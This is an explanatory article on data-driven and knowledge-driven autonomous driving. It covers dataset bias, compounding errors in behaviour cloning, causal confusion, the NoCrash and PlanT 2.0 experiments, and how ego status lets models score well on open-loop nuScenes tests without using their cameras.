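# Data-driven and knowledge-driven autonomous driving: dataset bias, overfitting, interpretability and the proposed remedies

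## What are data-driven and knowledge-driven driving?

In autonomous driving, software steers, accelerates and brakes a road vehicle. Most research is data-driven, meaning that engineers train a neural network on recorded or simulated driving, and the car's behaviour comes mainly from those examples. Knowledge-driven driving is a proposal to add common sense, reasoning and stored experience to the learned system, usually through a large language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text. Researchers at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory set out the proposal in two papers with several authors in common. *DiLu* (Wen, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes a driving agent built around a language model and a memory, and *Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2023) makes the general argument. Both papers criticise data-driven driving for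 bias, overfitting and a lack of interpretability.

### From sensors to steering

Driving software repeats a few tasks many times a second. Perception uses readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) to identify and locate things around the car, such as a cyclist ten metres ahead, a lane marking or a red light. Prediction estimates where other road users will be over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a path and speed for the car, and a controller converts these into steering, throttle and brake commands.

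A modular system gives each task to a separate piece of software, which passes a compact result to the next. Engineers can inspect these results. If the car brakes on an empty road, they can check whether the detector reported an obstacle that was not there. However, *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023), points out that the modules lack a common goal, since engineers tune a detector for detection accuracy and a planner for safety and comfort, and that errors compound from one module to the next. Modules can also leave out useful information. Li and colleagues give the example of a cyclist who looks back and may be about to turn. If the perception module passes on only a box around the cyclist, the planner does not receive that hint.

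An end-to-end model is a network that engineers train as a whole to turn sensor input into a planned path or control commands. Training adjusts every layer, including those that process the images, based on the quality of the plan. The idea dates from 1988, when a small network called ALVINN produced steering commands from a camera and a laser range finder. Guan, Liu and colleagues stress in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) that many current models keep recognisable internal stages. UniAD, for instance, still detects, tracks, maps and predicts, but its designers train all of these stages to serve the final plan.

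"Data-driven" therefore does not mean the same as "end-to-end". A modular driving system may combine a learned detector with a planner made of hand-written rules, or engineers may train every module on data.

### Copying an expert, or trial and error

The two main ways of training an end-to-end driver, according to *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026), are imitation learning and reinforcement learning. The simplest form of imitation is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on a record of expert driving. Each entry pairs a situation *s* with the action *a* that the expert took. Training adjusts the network π to minimise the average of

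ℓ(π(*s*), *a*)

over the record, where ℓ measures the distance between the network's action and the expert's. Suppose a driver brakes hard for a pedestrian and the network outputs a light touch of the brake. The difference is the error, and training shifts the network's weights to shrink it. The formula has no term for the pedestrian, for safety or for the driver's reasons. Whatever the network picks up about those, it picks up because it helps to reproduce the action.

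Copying human drivers can also be ambiguous, because the same camera image at a crossroads may precede a left turn, a right turn or neither, depending on where the driver was going. Conditional imitation learning addresses this by adding a navigation command, such as "turn left", to the input.

In reinforcement learning, the system learns without an expert's record. It acts, receives a numerical reward (for example, points for progress and a penalty for a collision) and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Because the car must be able to crash without causing harm, Chen and colleagues found that nearly all of the driving research on this method was confined to simulators. The reward must also be well designed, and they warned that simple rewards can encourage risky driving. Three years later, Guan and colleagues still described reinforcement learning as less dominant than imitation,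 and as most useful alongside it, for teaching a car to recover from its own errors. Imitation and reinforcement learning both count as data-driven, since simulated experience is also data.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test replays a recording, so the model's output never changes what happens next. The model uses the sensor data to predict a path for the next few seconds, and the tester measures how far this path lies from the one the human driver took. Such tests are cheap and use real traffic, but they can give good driving a low score. Chen and colleagues give the example of merging into a turning lane, where going at once and waiting a moment may both be safe. If the recorded driver went at once, a model that waits is off by a full lane's width and scores badly.

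In a closed-loop test, the model drives, nearly always in a simulator, and its actions affect what it sees next. If it steers a little too far left, the next image comes from a little too far left, and other vehicles may react. The tester records collisions, departures from the road, speeding, harsh braking and progress along the route. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) describes a general move towards tests of this kind. However, a model that drives well among simulated cars and rendered streets may not drive well among real ones.

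### Where data and road part company

Dataset bias is a systematic difference between the situations in the training data and those the car must handle. It can come from where the data was recorded. KITTI, a well-known early dataset, was recorded in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, so a driving system trained on it alone would have no examples of traffic that keeps to the left. Selecting scenes can also introduce bias. The 1,000 scenes in nuScenes, recorded in Boston and Singapore, were chosen by hand for dense traffic and rare events, which makes the dataset more useful for research but less representative of ordinary driving.

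A model overfits when it learns features peculiar to its training data. For example, if a company records all its drives in one town, where a large billboard stands just before a dangerous junction, a network could learn to associate slowing down with the billboard. It would do well on further drives through that town but fail at junctions in the next. Researchers check for overfitting by testing models in places left out of the training data. In the NoCrash benchmark, they train a model in one simulated town under certain weather and test it in another town under different weather.

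Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it is used in. External changes can cause it, such as swapping the camera or using a system at night after training it on daytime driving. The car's own mistakes can also cause it. Expert drivers rarely drift towards the kerb, so the training data contains few examples of what to do there. When a behaviour-cloned car drifts that way after a small error, it encounters views its training barely covered, makes a larger error, and drifts further.

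The long tail is the set of situations that are each rare but together matter for safety, such as a mattress on the motorway, a police officer waving traffic through a red light, or a horse on the road. Most recorded driving is uneventful lane-following, while dangerous moments are few, varied and hard to stage. A developer can record a great many hours of driving and still have at most one example of a given hazard.

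### The teenager and the truck

The case for knowledge-driven driving starts from a comparison with people. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, asked why an adolescent can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice and then handle situations that never came up in the lessons. In *Learning From Observation*, he compared those 20 hours with hundreds of thousands of hours for imitation learning and millions for reinforcement learning.

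Wen and colleagues conclude that human driving is "fundamentally knowledge-driven". They give the example of a truck ahead that is about to lose its cargo. A driver who has never seen this happen still stays back, because they know that loose things fall, that a fallen crate won't move out of the way, and that keeping a distance gives them time to react. Wen and colleagues argue that a data-driven system needs many similar scenes to learn the same behaviour. Li and colleagues make the point with the example of an ostrich running down a road, which a person will recognise if they have seen one in a zoo.

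The truck is a good example, but it leaves out the difficulty of perception. Common sense about falling crates helps with prediction and planning only after the perception system has detected that the load is loose, which could mean spotting a slack strap from forty metres away.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, disputes the 20-hour figure on the grounds that people are "fine-tuned on driving after a roughly two decade-long pretraining run". By the time teenagers take lessons, they have spent years judging distances, avoiding other people and riding in cars. Steven Byrnes, a researcher whose views the essay discusses, conceded that 30 hours of lessons cannot be fairly compared with a company's whole store of driving data. But he replied that no known general algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, videos and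 books and then learn to drive a real car in 30 hours. The essay considers it about 60% likely that a greatly enlarged version of an existing learning algorithm could match human drivers after some two years of varied driving experience, though with over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current in-car hardware. Nobody has run that experiment. The comparison still supports the claim that people can learn to drive in 20 hours largely because of what they already know, but it leaves open what sort of knowledge that is and how a machine should get it.

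LeCun and the Shanghai group disagree on that. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) proposes a world model, an internal model that predicts how a scene will develop and what an action will lead to, and that is learned largely by watching. A teenager who has never driven on snow, for example, can still work out that it is slippery. Slides by LeCun (2024) add that most human and animal knowledge is non-verbal, which counts against text as its source. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that by July 2026 LeCun had left Meta to build world models at a start-up and was calling large language models a dead end. He thus rejects the remedy that others drew from his question, which opens the argument for language-model drivers.

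LeCun's remedy is at an early stage in autonomous driving. Choromanska (2026), in *AD-E2E-JEPA*, tested a world model of the kind he favours without training a driving policy. The model compared 256 candidate paths by their predicted outcomes and came within 4.0 metres of goals that lay 20 metres away on average. With 8,192 candidates, it came within 2.8 metres. Each goal was an observation from later in the recording, so the test did not cover choosing where to go. A component pretrained in the same work also raised an imitation-learned driver's composite driving score from 80.2 to 85.4, which suggests that world models may assist data-driven systems before they replace any.

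LeCun has continued to use driving as a counterexample. Meta's AI chief took the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 as a sign of approaching superintelligence. *La superintelligence est en train d'arriver* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that LeCun retorted that an AI that still cannot drive is an odd sort of superintelligence. In his 2024 slides, he made the more careful claim that AI still lacks unlimited "Level 5" autonomy, meaning the ability to drive a car anywhere and in all conditions.

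### Three paradigms and three components

Li and colleagues propose knowledge-driven driving as the successor to two earlier paradigms, rule-driven and data-driven. In the rule-driven paradigm, people write driving rules in human terms, such as stopping at a red light or keeping a set distance. The rules are readable, but they work poorly with noisy measurements and the variety of real streets. In the data-driven paradigm, a network builds its own internal representation from large amounts of data. This handles noise and complexity, but Li and colleagues argue that the representation lacks the logic of human concepts and the ease with which people combine them, as in "loose" plus "cargo". The knowledge-driven paradigm would combine the two approaches. A system would draw on data from many domains, form general knowledge that people can express in words, apply it to new scenes and revise it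 after mistakes.

The proposal has three components:

- **Datasets and benchmarks.** Recordings gain a layer of human knowledge, mostly in language. BDD-X, for example, pairs over 77 hours of driving video with written reasons for what the driver did.
- **Environment.** The system needs somewhere to act and fail at low cost. Li and colleagues include simulators, realistic reconstructions of recorded streets, and world models that can generate rare events.
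- **Driver agent.** A language model, or one that also takes in images, interprets the scene, recalls similar ones from memory, plans, and reflects on what went wrong.

Wen and colleagues divide the same idea a little differently, with memory as a component of its own and no separate place for datasets.

### Three charges and a cure

Li and colleagues treat the faults as a single chain: reliance on data exposes a system to bias, bias leads to overfitting, and overfitting leaves the system unable to handle rare or unfamiliar situations. These faults stem from the assumption that training examples and future situations are independent draws from the same distribution, which does not hold on real roads. However, bias and overfitting can be reduced separately. A company can reduce bias by recording in more cities without changing its training method, or reduce overfitting by using a better training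 method on the same recordings.

To establish bias, a researcher has to show that the data differ from real road conditions in a way that causes bad driving. Li and colleagues add that a finite dataset can never cover an unlimited number of unusual cases, which is true but does not establish how safe a car becomes as the dataset grows. To establish overfitting, a researcher has to measure a drop in performance between familiar and unfamiliar conditions. The evidence for these criticisms is also narrower than their wording suggests. Wen and colleagues cite, among others, a 2019 study by Codevilla and colleagues. According to *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), that study used a simulator to expose bias and poor generalisation in behaviour cloning, which is one of several data-driven methods.

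Uninterpretability is a separate fault from poor driving, since a car can drive well even if nobody can work out why it acts as it does, and can drive badly for obvious reasons. The test is whether engineers can find out why the car acted and use the answer to predict or repair its behaviour. The criticism applies more to end-to-end models than to modular ones, because engineers can inspect a modular system's intermediate results even when every module is learned.

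Even if data-driven driving were shown to have all these faults, it would not follow that adding knowledge fixes them. Showing that requires comparing the same driving system with and without the added knowledge, preferably in closed loop and in scenes new to both versions. Li and colleagues instead offer a diagram in which a knowledge-driven system can handle a far wider range of situations than any data-driven one. The diagram illustrates their hypothesis and is not based on measurements.

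They would still use data. The new paradigm, they write, "does not completely detach" from data-driven approaches, and their agents keep learned perception and further training on driving scenes. They add that a car cannot rely entirely on a language model's output for its final decisions, and they call driving by language model alone a transitional approach. The language model itself is trained on massive collections of text. The two camps differ over where the knowledge comes from and how the car uses it. A behaviour-cloned network has to learn caution around loose cargo from drives in which someone was cautious, and it stores what it learns in weights that nobody can read. A language model can learn the same caution from written accounts of how objects fall and why drivers keep their distance, and can put it into words before the car acts.

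## How does bias in driving data become bad driving?

The trouble starts with the behaviour-cloning objective, which Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, write as a search for the network weights θ that minimise

Σᵢ ℓ(π(*o*ᵢ, *c*ᵢ; θ), *a*ᵢ)

Here *o*ᵢ is the camera image and the car's speed at moment *i*, and *c*ᵢ is the navigation command. As before, ℓ is the error measure and *a*ᵢ is the expert's action. The sum gives every moment the same weight, whether the car is driving down an empty lane or a child has just run out in front of it.

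### What the average rewards

Suppose 92% of a recording is lane keeping, 5% is turns and 3% is lane changes. The table gives made-up error figures for two networks.

| Manoeuvre | Share of recording | Error of network A | Error of network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | 92% | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Turns | 5% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lane changes | 3% | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| Weighted average | | 0.147 | 0.134 |

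Training favours network B even though its lane changes are 50% worse. Its small improvement in lane keeping lowers the average error by 0.028, while its worse lane changes raise it by only 0.015. A big enough network with enough examples could avoid this trade-off and reduce all three errors together, but a recording like this one has few lane changes to learn from.

Giving rare actions more weight in training is an obvious remedy, but it can make driving worse. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) tested it for *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* in CARLA, the open-source simulator used in most academic closed-loop research. Their network chose among eight target speeds, which are usually weighted so that rare speeds count more than common ones. Removing the weights raised the driving score from 82 to 85. (This score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied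 by a factor that shrinks with each infraction.) They suspect that the problem was the low weight on zero, the most common target speed. Many of the zeros come from waiting at red lights, where the network learns little after the first few seconds, but others come from stopping for a pedestrian. Because all of them had a low weight, the network incurred little penalty for missing the short stops.

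Zimmerlin and colleagues had more success when they selected frames by whether the expert's target speed or path had changed since the previous frame. They kept every frame with a change and a random 14% of the rest. Discarding the other, repetitive frames left 51% of the data. They doubled the number of passes over it to keep the amount of training similar, and the score on CARLA's official test routes rose slightly, from 5.2 to 5.6, compared with 6.9 for the best entrant.

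### How small errors grow

Small errors can also carry a behaviour-cloned car away from anything its training covered. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved on the damage this can do. Let *T* be the number of decisions in a drive and ε the chance of a wrong decision in situations the expert visited. If each decision costs between 0 and 1, then

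cost of the network ≤ cost of the expert + *T*²ε

The square comes from two factors of *T*. The network makes *T* decisions, each with probability ε of a mistake. After a mistake, the car may be in a situation the training data never covered, and in the worst case the network gets every remaining decision wrong, which can be nearly *T* of them.

Ten seconds of driving at ten decisions a second gives *T* = 100. With ε = 0.001, the expected number of mistakes would be 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, or one in ten drives, if mistakes didn't affect later decisions. The bound allows an average of up to 100² × 0.001 = 10 mistakes per drive. Doubling the drive to 20 seconds doubles the expected number without such effects to 0.2 and quadruples the bound to 40. At *T* = 1,000, the bound reaches 1,000, so it no longer rules out a wrong decision at every step.

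This is a worst case. Some problems do reach it, but a car that drifts ten centimetres in a wide lane can usually steer back, provided that the network has learned how. Ross and colleagues designed DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation") to teach it:

1. Train a network on the expert's drives.
2. Let the network drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
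4. Add the answers to the dataset, retrain on all of it, and repeat from step 2.

The extra cost is then about *uTε*, where *u* is the most that a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* is small. With *u* = 3 and the numbers above, the extra cost is 0.3 instead of 10. This comparison slightly favors DAgger, because ε now refers to the situations that the network's own driving leads to, where a low error may be harder to achieve. If the expert can't recover from a mistake, *u* can be as large as *T*, which removes the advantage.

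Ross and colleagues tested behaviour cloning and DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that bad steering ends in a fall. Extra laps by a human expert did not help the behaviour-cloned driver, because the laps were all very similar and did not show how to recover. With DAgger, which added one lap per round, the driver stopped falling off after 15 rounds. More expert data also failed to help the cloned player in Super Mario Bros., which often got stuck right up against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before obstacles, so the data did not show how to get out of that position.

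Using DAgger on a real road would mean letting a partly trained network make mistakes in traffic, so researchers often create the mistakes artificially instead. Codevilla and colleagues, for example, briefly disturbed their simulated expert's steering and trained the network on the expert's corrections but not on the drift caused by the disturbance.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) derived a less pessimistic bound in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. They proved that with a logarithmic loss, the performance gap between behaviour cloning and the expert can grow in proportion to *T* instead of *T*², and that methods like DAgger cannot do better without further assumptions. For a deterministic expert, their result requires that some network in the family being trained could reproduce the expert exactly. Simulated driving often fails to meet this condition because the expert reacts to things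 that the network's camera does not capture. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) adds that accuracy on the expert's path is evidence only about behaviour close to that path. A few large errors can destabilise a system, however well it would have copied the expert afterwards.

### The brake light on the dashboard

A misleading cue in the data can cause the first mistake from which errors compound. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives an image of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. The first network learns to brake when the light is on, which matches the recordings almost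 perfectly. On the road, however, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the network has no cue to start braking. The second network has to learn to brake for pedestrians ahead, and it drives well.

Causal confusion of this kind is hard to catch by testing on held-out recordings, because the misleading cue works there too. De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, in which a network given the car's past positions predicted held-out expert actions better than one without them (perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But it drove worse, needing 2.9 interventions against 1.3 and having 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though the collision figures varied widely. Past positions contain useful information, but they also reveal the driver's most recent actions, which drivers usually continue.

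De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two simple control tasks and three Atari games by adding the previous action to the input. In Pong, the network given the previous action had a lower error on held-out data but scored fewer points in play. To fix this, they trained one network that could work with any subset of its inputs, then let it act with different subsets to see which earned the most reward. In the two control tasks, this identified the true causes within tens of trial runs. They did not test the method on driving, where trial runs would involve real or simulated crashes and the number of possible subsets doubles with each added input.

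Researchers disagree about what to call the problem. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that one earlier work attributed the failures to distribution shift, not causal confusion. The two explanations are compatible, since a misleading cue does no harm until conditions change. Guo and colleagues consider the problem unsolved under either name, because each instance has so far needed its own fix and nobody has shown that a fix for one works on another.

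### The NoCrash experiments

Codevilla and colleagues looked for these faults in a more realistic setting. A simulated expert with access to exact positions drove around one CARLA town in four kinds of weather. The researchers kept 100 hours of this driving and trained their main model on 10 of them. In the NoCrash benchmark, a trip succeeds if the car reaches its goal in time without a collision.

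| Test conditions | Empty streets | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training town and weather | 97% | 83% | 42% |
| New town and new weather | 90% | 56% | 24% |

Dense traffic lowered the success rate by 55 points even in the town where the model had trained, whereas moving to a new town and new weather lowered it by only seven points on empty streets. However, the model managed only 66% on empty streets in the new town under *familiar* weather, which should have been easier than new weather. Codevilla and colleagues note that others had seen the same pattern, which suggests that less familiar conditions are not always harder for the model. Success is also a lenient measure, since running a red light does not end a trip. On empty streets, the model crossed 47% of lights on red in the training town and 64% in the new town and weather.

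They then compared models trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours, with four training runs for each amount. In most conditions, 10 hours gave the best results. Going from 10 to 100 hours raised the success rate in regular traffic in the training town from 83% to 87%, but lowered it on empty streets in the new town and weather from 91% to 55%. The 100-hour model hit fewer things there, but 42% of its trips ran out of time, compared with 4% for the 10-hour model. It also ran fewer red lights than the 10-hour model in the training town (27%) but more in the new town and weather (78%). The gains in the training town and losses in the new conditions suggest overfitting.

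The inertia problem, in which a stopped car stays stopped, caused many of the timeouts. In a 30-second wait at a red light, recorded ten times a second, the car is stationary with no throttle in 299 of the 300 frames and sets off in the remaining one. A network that learns to stay still whenever its speed is zero matches the expert in 99.7% of these frames without using the light. Once the car stops, its speed remains zero, so the network keeps it stopped. Codevilla and colleagues attributed a failure to inertia if the car applied no throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out. The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data.

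The model needs its speed to determine when to accelerate or brake, so the researchers kept speed as an input and also trained the network to predict it from the image. Speed is part of ego status, which can also act as a shortcut in open-loop tests. The prediction task was meant to make the network use visual cues such as free space ahead. In the new town and weather, it raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but some cars still failed to move off.

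Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, point out that fixing inertia can cause crashes, since a car that uses more throttle is more likely to hit something. They compressed a bird's-eye view of the scene into 128 variables and kept only those whose past values helped predict the expert's speed. Two variables passed this test, and a small network used them to set the car's speed. In CARLA, inertia failures fell by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30% compared with earlier methods. The test identifies true causes only if the 128 variables include everything that affects speed, which is a strong assumption on a busy street.

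The NoCrash results also depended on the random seed, which set the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples. Codevilla and colleagues trained the same model 12 times with different seeds and estimated that success in dense traffic could vary by 42%, or by 38% if the network had first learned to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. With identical data and settings, one seed produced a model that often ran into other vehicles and another produced one that kept stopping for no reason. A difference between two individual models may therefore be weak evidence about their data.

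The finding that 10 hours of training data beat 100 is also narrower than it sounds. All 100 hours came from one town and one expert, who held 35 km/h on straight roads and never changed lanes or overtook, so the extra hours added little variety. Among models without ImageNet pretraining, those trained on 100 hours had the highest success rates, but they still did worse than pretrained models trained on less data. The experiment shows that more data can make a driving model worse when the data is repetitive. Later scaling studies used larger and more varied datasets.

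### An expert that sees too much

By 2024, researchers had a stronger expert for driving networks to copy, a set of hand-written rules called PDM-Lite. It reads exact positions and speeds from the CARLA simulator and can handle all 38 of CARLA's newer hazard scenarios. Zimmerlin and colleagues found that this skill could make PDM-Lite a poor example to copy. By default, it slows down for a pedestrian who is about to step into the road, even if a parked car hides them. A network that copies this has to brake for someone it cannot see, so it must guess when to brake from whatever else is in view.

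Zimmerlin and colleagues changed the expert's rules so that it braked later and more sharply, stopping about four metres from a pedestrian who was by then clearly visible. Networks trained on the new recordings had roughly a quarter as many pedestrian collisions. The expert's own collision rate did not change, so testing the expert alone would not have revealed the difference.

Errors can also compound when the expert has information that the network lacks. In one night-time failure, a pedestrian was barely visible until the headlights reached them. The expert knew where the pedestrian was and would have slowed earlier. The network did not slow early enough, so it reached a combination of speed and distance from the pedestrian that the expert had never encountered, and it had not learned emergency braking for that situation.

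*LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) took the idea further. It stopped the expert from reacting to anything outside the network's camera view, slowed it down at night and in heavy rain, and made it leave more room for oncoming cars when it turned. With the same network and amount of data, the driving score on routes of about two kilometres rose from 22.5 to 34.1. On very short routes of about 150 metres, it rose only from 83.6 to 84.9, perhaps because the network had less time to make mistakes.

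The network also learned a shortcut from its navigation input. It received its route as widely spaced target points and tended to steer straight for the next one, even if another vehicle was in the way. Changing how the network used the points, and supplying three at a time instead of one, raised the score on the longer routes to 42.1. But the car strayed from its route more often. Steering toward the target point had partly made up for compounding error by bringing the car back after it drifted.

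The final system used more data, more sensors and a larger network. It scored 95 on the short routes, close to the expert's 97, and 62 on the longer ones, where the expert scored 73. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap largely to compounding errors and to the network's inability to recover once it leaves the route. They suggest trying DAgger or reinforcement learning next.

### Moving the traffic cones

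When a camera-based driver fails, it can be hard to tell whether it misread the scene or chose the wrong action. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, avoided this difficulty by studying a privileged planner, which receives a list of exact object positions from CARLA. Perception errors cannot explain its mistakes, and a researcher can move an object by changing a number. The planner learned by copying PDM-Lite and was a strong driver by the standards of the field, with a score of 92.4 on the short routes. They then altered scenes one detail at a time:

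- **Roadworks in another place.** They moved a construction site from the car's lane to the opposite lane, and then to the side of the road. The planner still swerved as if the site were in its own lane.
- **Roadworks without cones.** They removed the cones but left the large warning sign standing in the lane. The planner did not react to the sign.
- **A closer obstacle.** They placed the car nearer to the obstacle than the expert ever started its lane change. The planner did not steer more sharply, and its path ran into the obstacle.
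- **A turned car.** They rotated the car on the spot while oncoming traffic blocked the way round an obstacle. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving.

The last result is a clear case of causal confusion. The expert pulled out only when the road was clear, so in the data the road was always clear when the car was angled to pull out. The planner learned to treat the car's angle as evidence that it was safe to go. Once the car had begun to pull out, its angle could therefore lead the planner to continue into oncoming traffic.

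Gerstenecker and colleagues left the car's current speed out of the input because including it had made driving worse through causal confusion. But when they raised the speed limit in a scene with a crossing pedestrian, the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian. The planner appeared to be estimating the car's speed from the speed limit. *Aero-VPA* (2026) reports a similar effect in a drone, whose controller relied on measured speed when the last speed command was withheld. Removing a misleading input may therefore just make the network rely on the next best correlate.

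The planner also kept accelerating after collisions. Its training data contained only successful drives, so it had no example of what to do after a crash.

These tests show that biased demonstrations are enough to produce dangerous driving, even with perfect perception, but not how common such faults are in cars that learn from people. PDM-Lite makes nearly the same lane change every time, and CARLA's roadworks always look alike, whereas human drivers and real roadworks vary. Gerstenecker and colleagues recommend more varied obstacles, more varied expert behaviour and larger safety margins, but they did not retrain the planner on such data to see which faults would disappear.

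## Do good test scores show that a model uses what it sees?

PlanT 2.0 drove well in closed loop, and its faults appeared only when researchers altered the scenes. Researchers have tested many end-to-end models on an easier, open-loop task that compares them with the human drivers recorded in nuScenes. In 2023, two groups showed that a small network without camera input could match the leading models on this test.

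### How nuScenes scores a path

At each test moment, the model predicts the car's position every half second for the next three seconds, which gives six points. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance between a predicted point and the human driver's position at the same instant. If the model puts the car at (20, 0) and the driver was at (17, 1), the error is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2 metres. Researchers average these errors over the first one, two and three seconds, and often quote the mean of the three results.

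Researchers calculate the collision rate by placing a car-sized box at each predicted point and checking whether it overlaps a recorded vehicle or pedestrian. Many groups did this on a grid of half-metre squares, which is coarse enough to count a near miss as a collision. *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (Zhai, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 2% of the human drivers' own paths counted as collisions on such a grid, although none of the drivers had hit anything.

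Zhiqi Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) at Nanjing University and NVIDIA describe two further errors in the usual code in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (This is not the Li who co-wrote the proposal for knowledge-driven driving.) The code kept the car's box facing its original direction even when the car turned. It also averaged collisions over the six points of a path, so a path that hit a parked car only at the last point counted as one sixth of a collision. The researchers corrected both errors and used 10-centimetre squares.

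nuScenes has no official planning score, so groups wrote their own versions. As Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues note in *NAVSIM* (2024), this led to inconsistent comparisons.

### Planning without cameras

AD-MLP, a network by Zhai and colleagues, takes 21 numbers as input. They give the car's position and heading at four past moments, its velocity and acceleration, and a command to go left, right or straight. Two hidden layers of 512 units turn these numbers into a path.

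AD-MLP had an average error of 0.29 metres. The error was 0.37 metres for VAD, an end-to-end model that detects vehicles and draws a local map before it plans, even though VAD received camera images as well as ego status. VAD had the lower collision rate, at 0.14% against 0.19%, but Zhai and colleagues calculate that this gap amounts to two or three samples out of 4,819.

With past positions alone, AD-MLP's error was 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration cut it to 0.49, then adding velocity cut it to 0.35 and adding the command cut it to 0.29. A car's present motion largely determines where it will be three seconds later. At a steady 10 metres per second, a car travels 30 metres in that time. Gentle braking at 1 metre per second squared shortens that by 4.5 metres, but the acceleration reading already reflects the braking. The command also contains some of the answer, because researchers derive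 it from the human driver's future path. The command is "left" if the driver moves more than two metres to the left in the next three seconds.

Li and colleagues objected to using past positions because a human driver had produced them. Their network without cameras, Ego-MLP, uses only the current ego status and the command. They also built BEV-Planner, a deliberately simple camera model that converts images into a bird's-eye view and predicts a path from it, without learning to detect objects or lanes. The table gives their results, averaged over the three time horizons. The last column shows a measure they added, the share of paths that hit the edge of the road.

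| System | Ego status | L2 error | Collisions | Road edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at current speed | Yes | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP (no cameras) | Yes | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | No | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD | Yes | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | No | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD | Yes | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| BEV-Planner | No | 0.55 m | 0.59% | 4.26% |
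| BEV-Planner++ | Yes | 0.35 m | 0.34% | 3.16% |

Without ego status, UniAD and VAD had larger L2 errors than a rule that continues at the current speed. They came close to Ego-MLP only when they received ego status too. This is partly because the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of nuScenes, so continuing as before is usually about right.

### What the cameras contributed

These scores show that a model can score well without visual input. To test whether VAD used its cameras, Li and colleagues took the version trained with ego status and corrupted its inputs one at a time.

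Replacing every image with a blank one reduced VAD's detection and mapping scores to zero but raised its L2 error only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Leaving the images intact and halving the speed reading raised the error to 3.19 metres, and a false reading of 100 metres per second raised it to 208 metres. Some increase is reasonable, because speed affects where a car will be. But VAD also received images from several successive moments, which contained evidence of the true speed, and it did not use them to correct the reading.

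The blank images did more harm than the L2 error reflects, raising VAD's collision rate from 0.33% to 0.54% and its road-edge rate from 2.47% to 3.71%. The cameras therefore mattered in a minority of situations, too few to change the average distance much. A version of VAD without ego status depended on the cameras far more, and its error rose from 1.25 to 4.33 metres when the images went blank. VAD could evidently learn to plan from images, but it relied on them much less when it could use ego status, which made it easier to match the human path.

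The road-edge measure also changed the ranking. Ego-MLP uses no camera images, so it cannot detect bends in the road. It had a smaller L2 error than UniAD with ego status, but it hit the road edge nearly twice as often, in 2.93% of cases against 1.59%.

Li and colleagues found that UniAD's final step, which moves the planned path away from other road users, reduced its collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51%. But the step ignored the road's shape and raised the road-edge rate from 1.72% to 7.83%. Anyone who looked only at collisions would have counted the step as an improvement in safety.

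Average scores can also make useful perception look harmful. When Li and colleagues trained BEV-Planner to draw a map as well, its L2 error rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres and its overall collision rate from 0.59% to 0.89%, but its collision rate on turns fell from 2.25% to 0.78%. The losses on straight roads outweighed this gain because dataset bias affected the test as well as the training, and turns make up only 13% of the test samples.

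The road-edge measure also has a weakness, because a car that stays still never leaves the road. When VAD received a speed of zero, it planned to stay almost still, and its road-edge rate of 1.23% was lower than that of any system in the table.

### Separating the scene from the car's motion

Ego status can enter a model unnoticed. UniAD's released version did not pass it to the planner, but did use it to build the bird's-eye view. Removing it from that stage raised the L2 error from 0.66 to 1.03 metres. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, consider this early use of ego status the main cause of the shortcut, and think the lack of turns in the data makes it worse.

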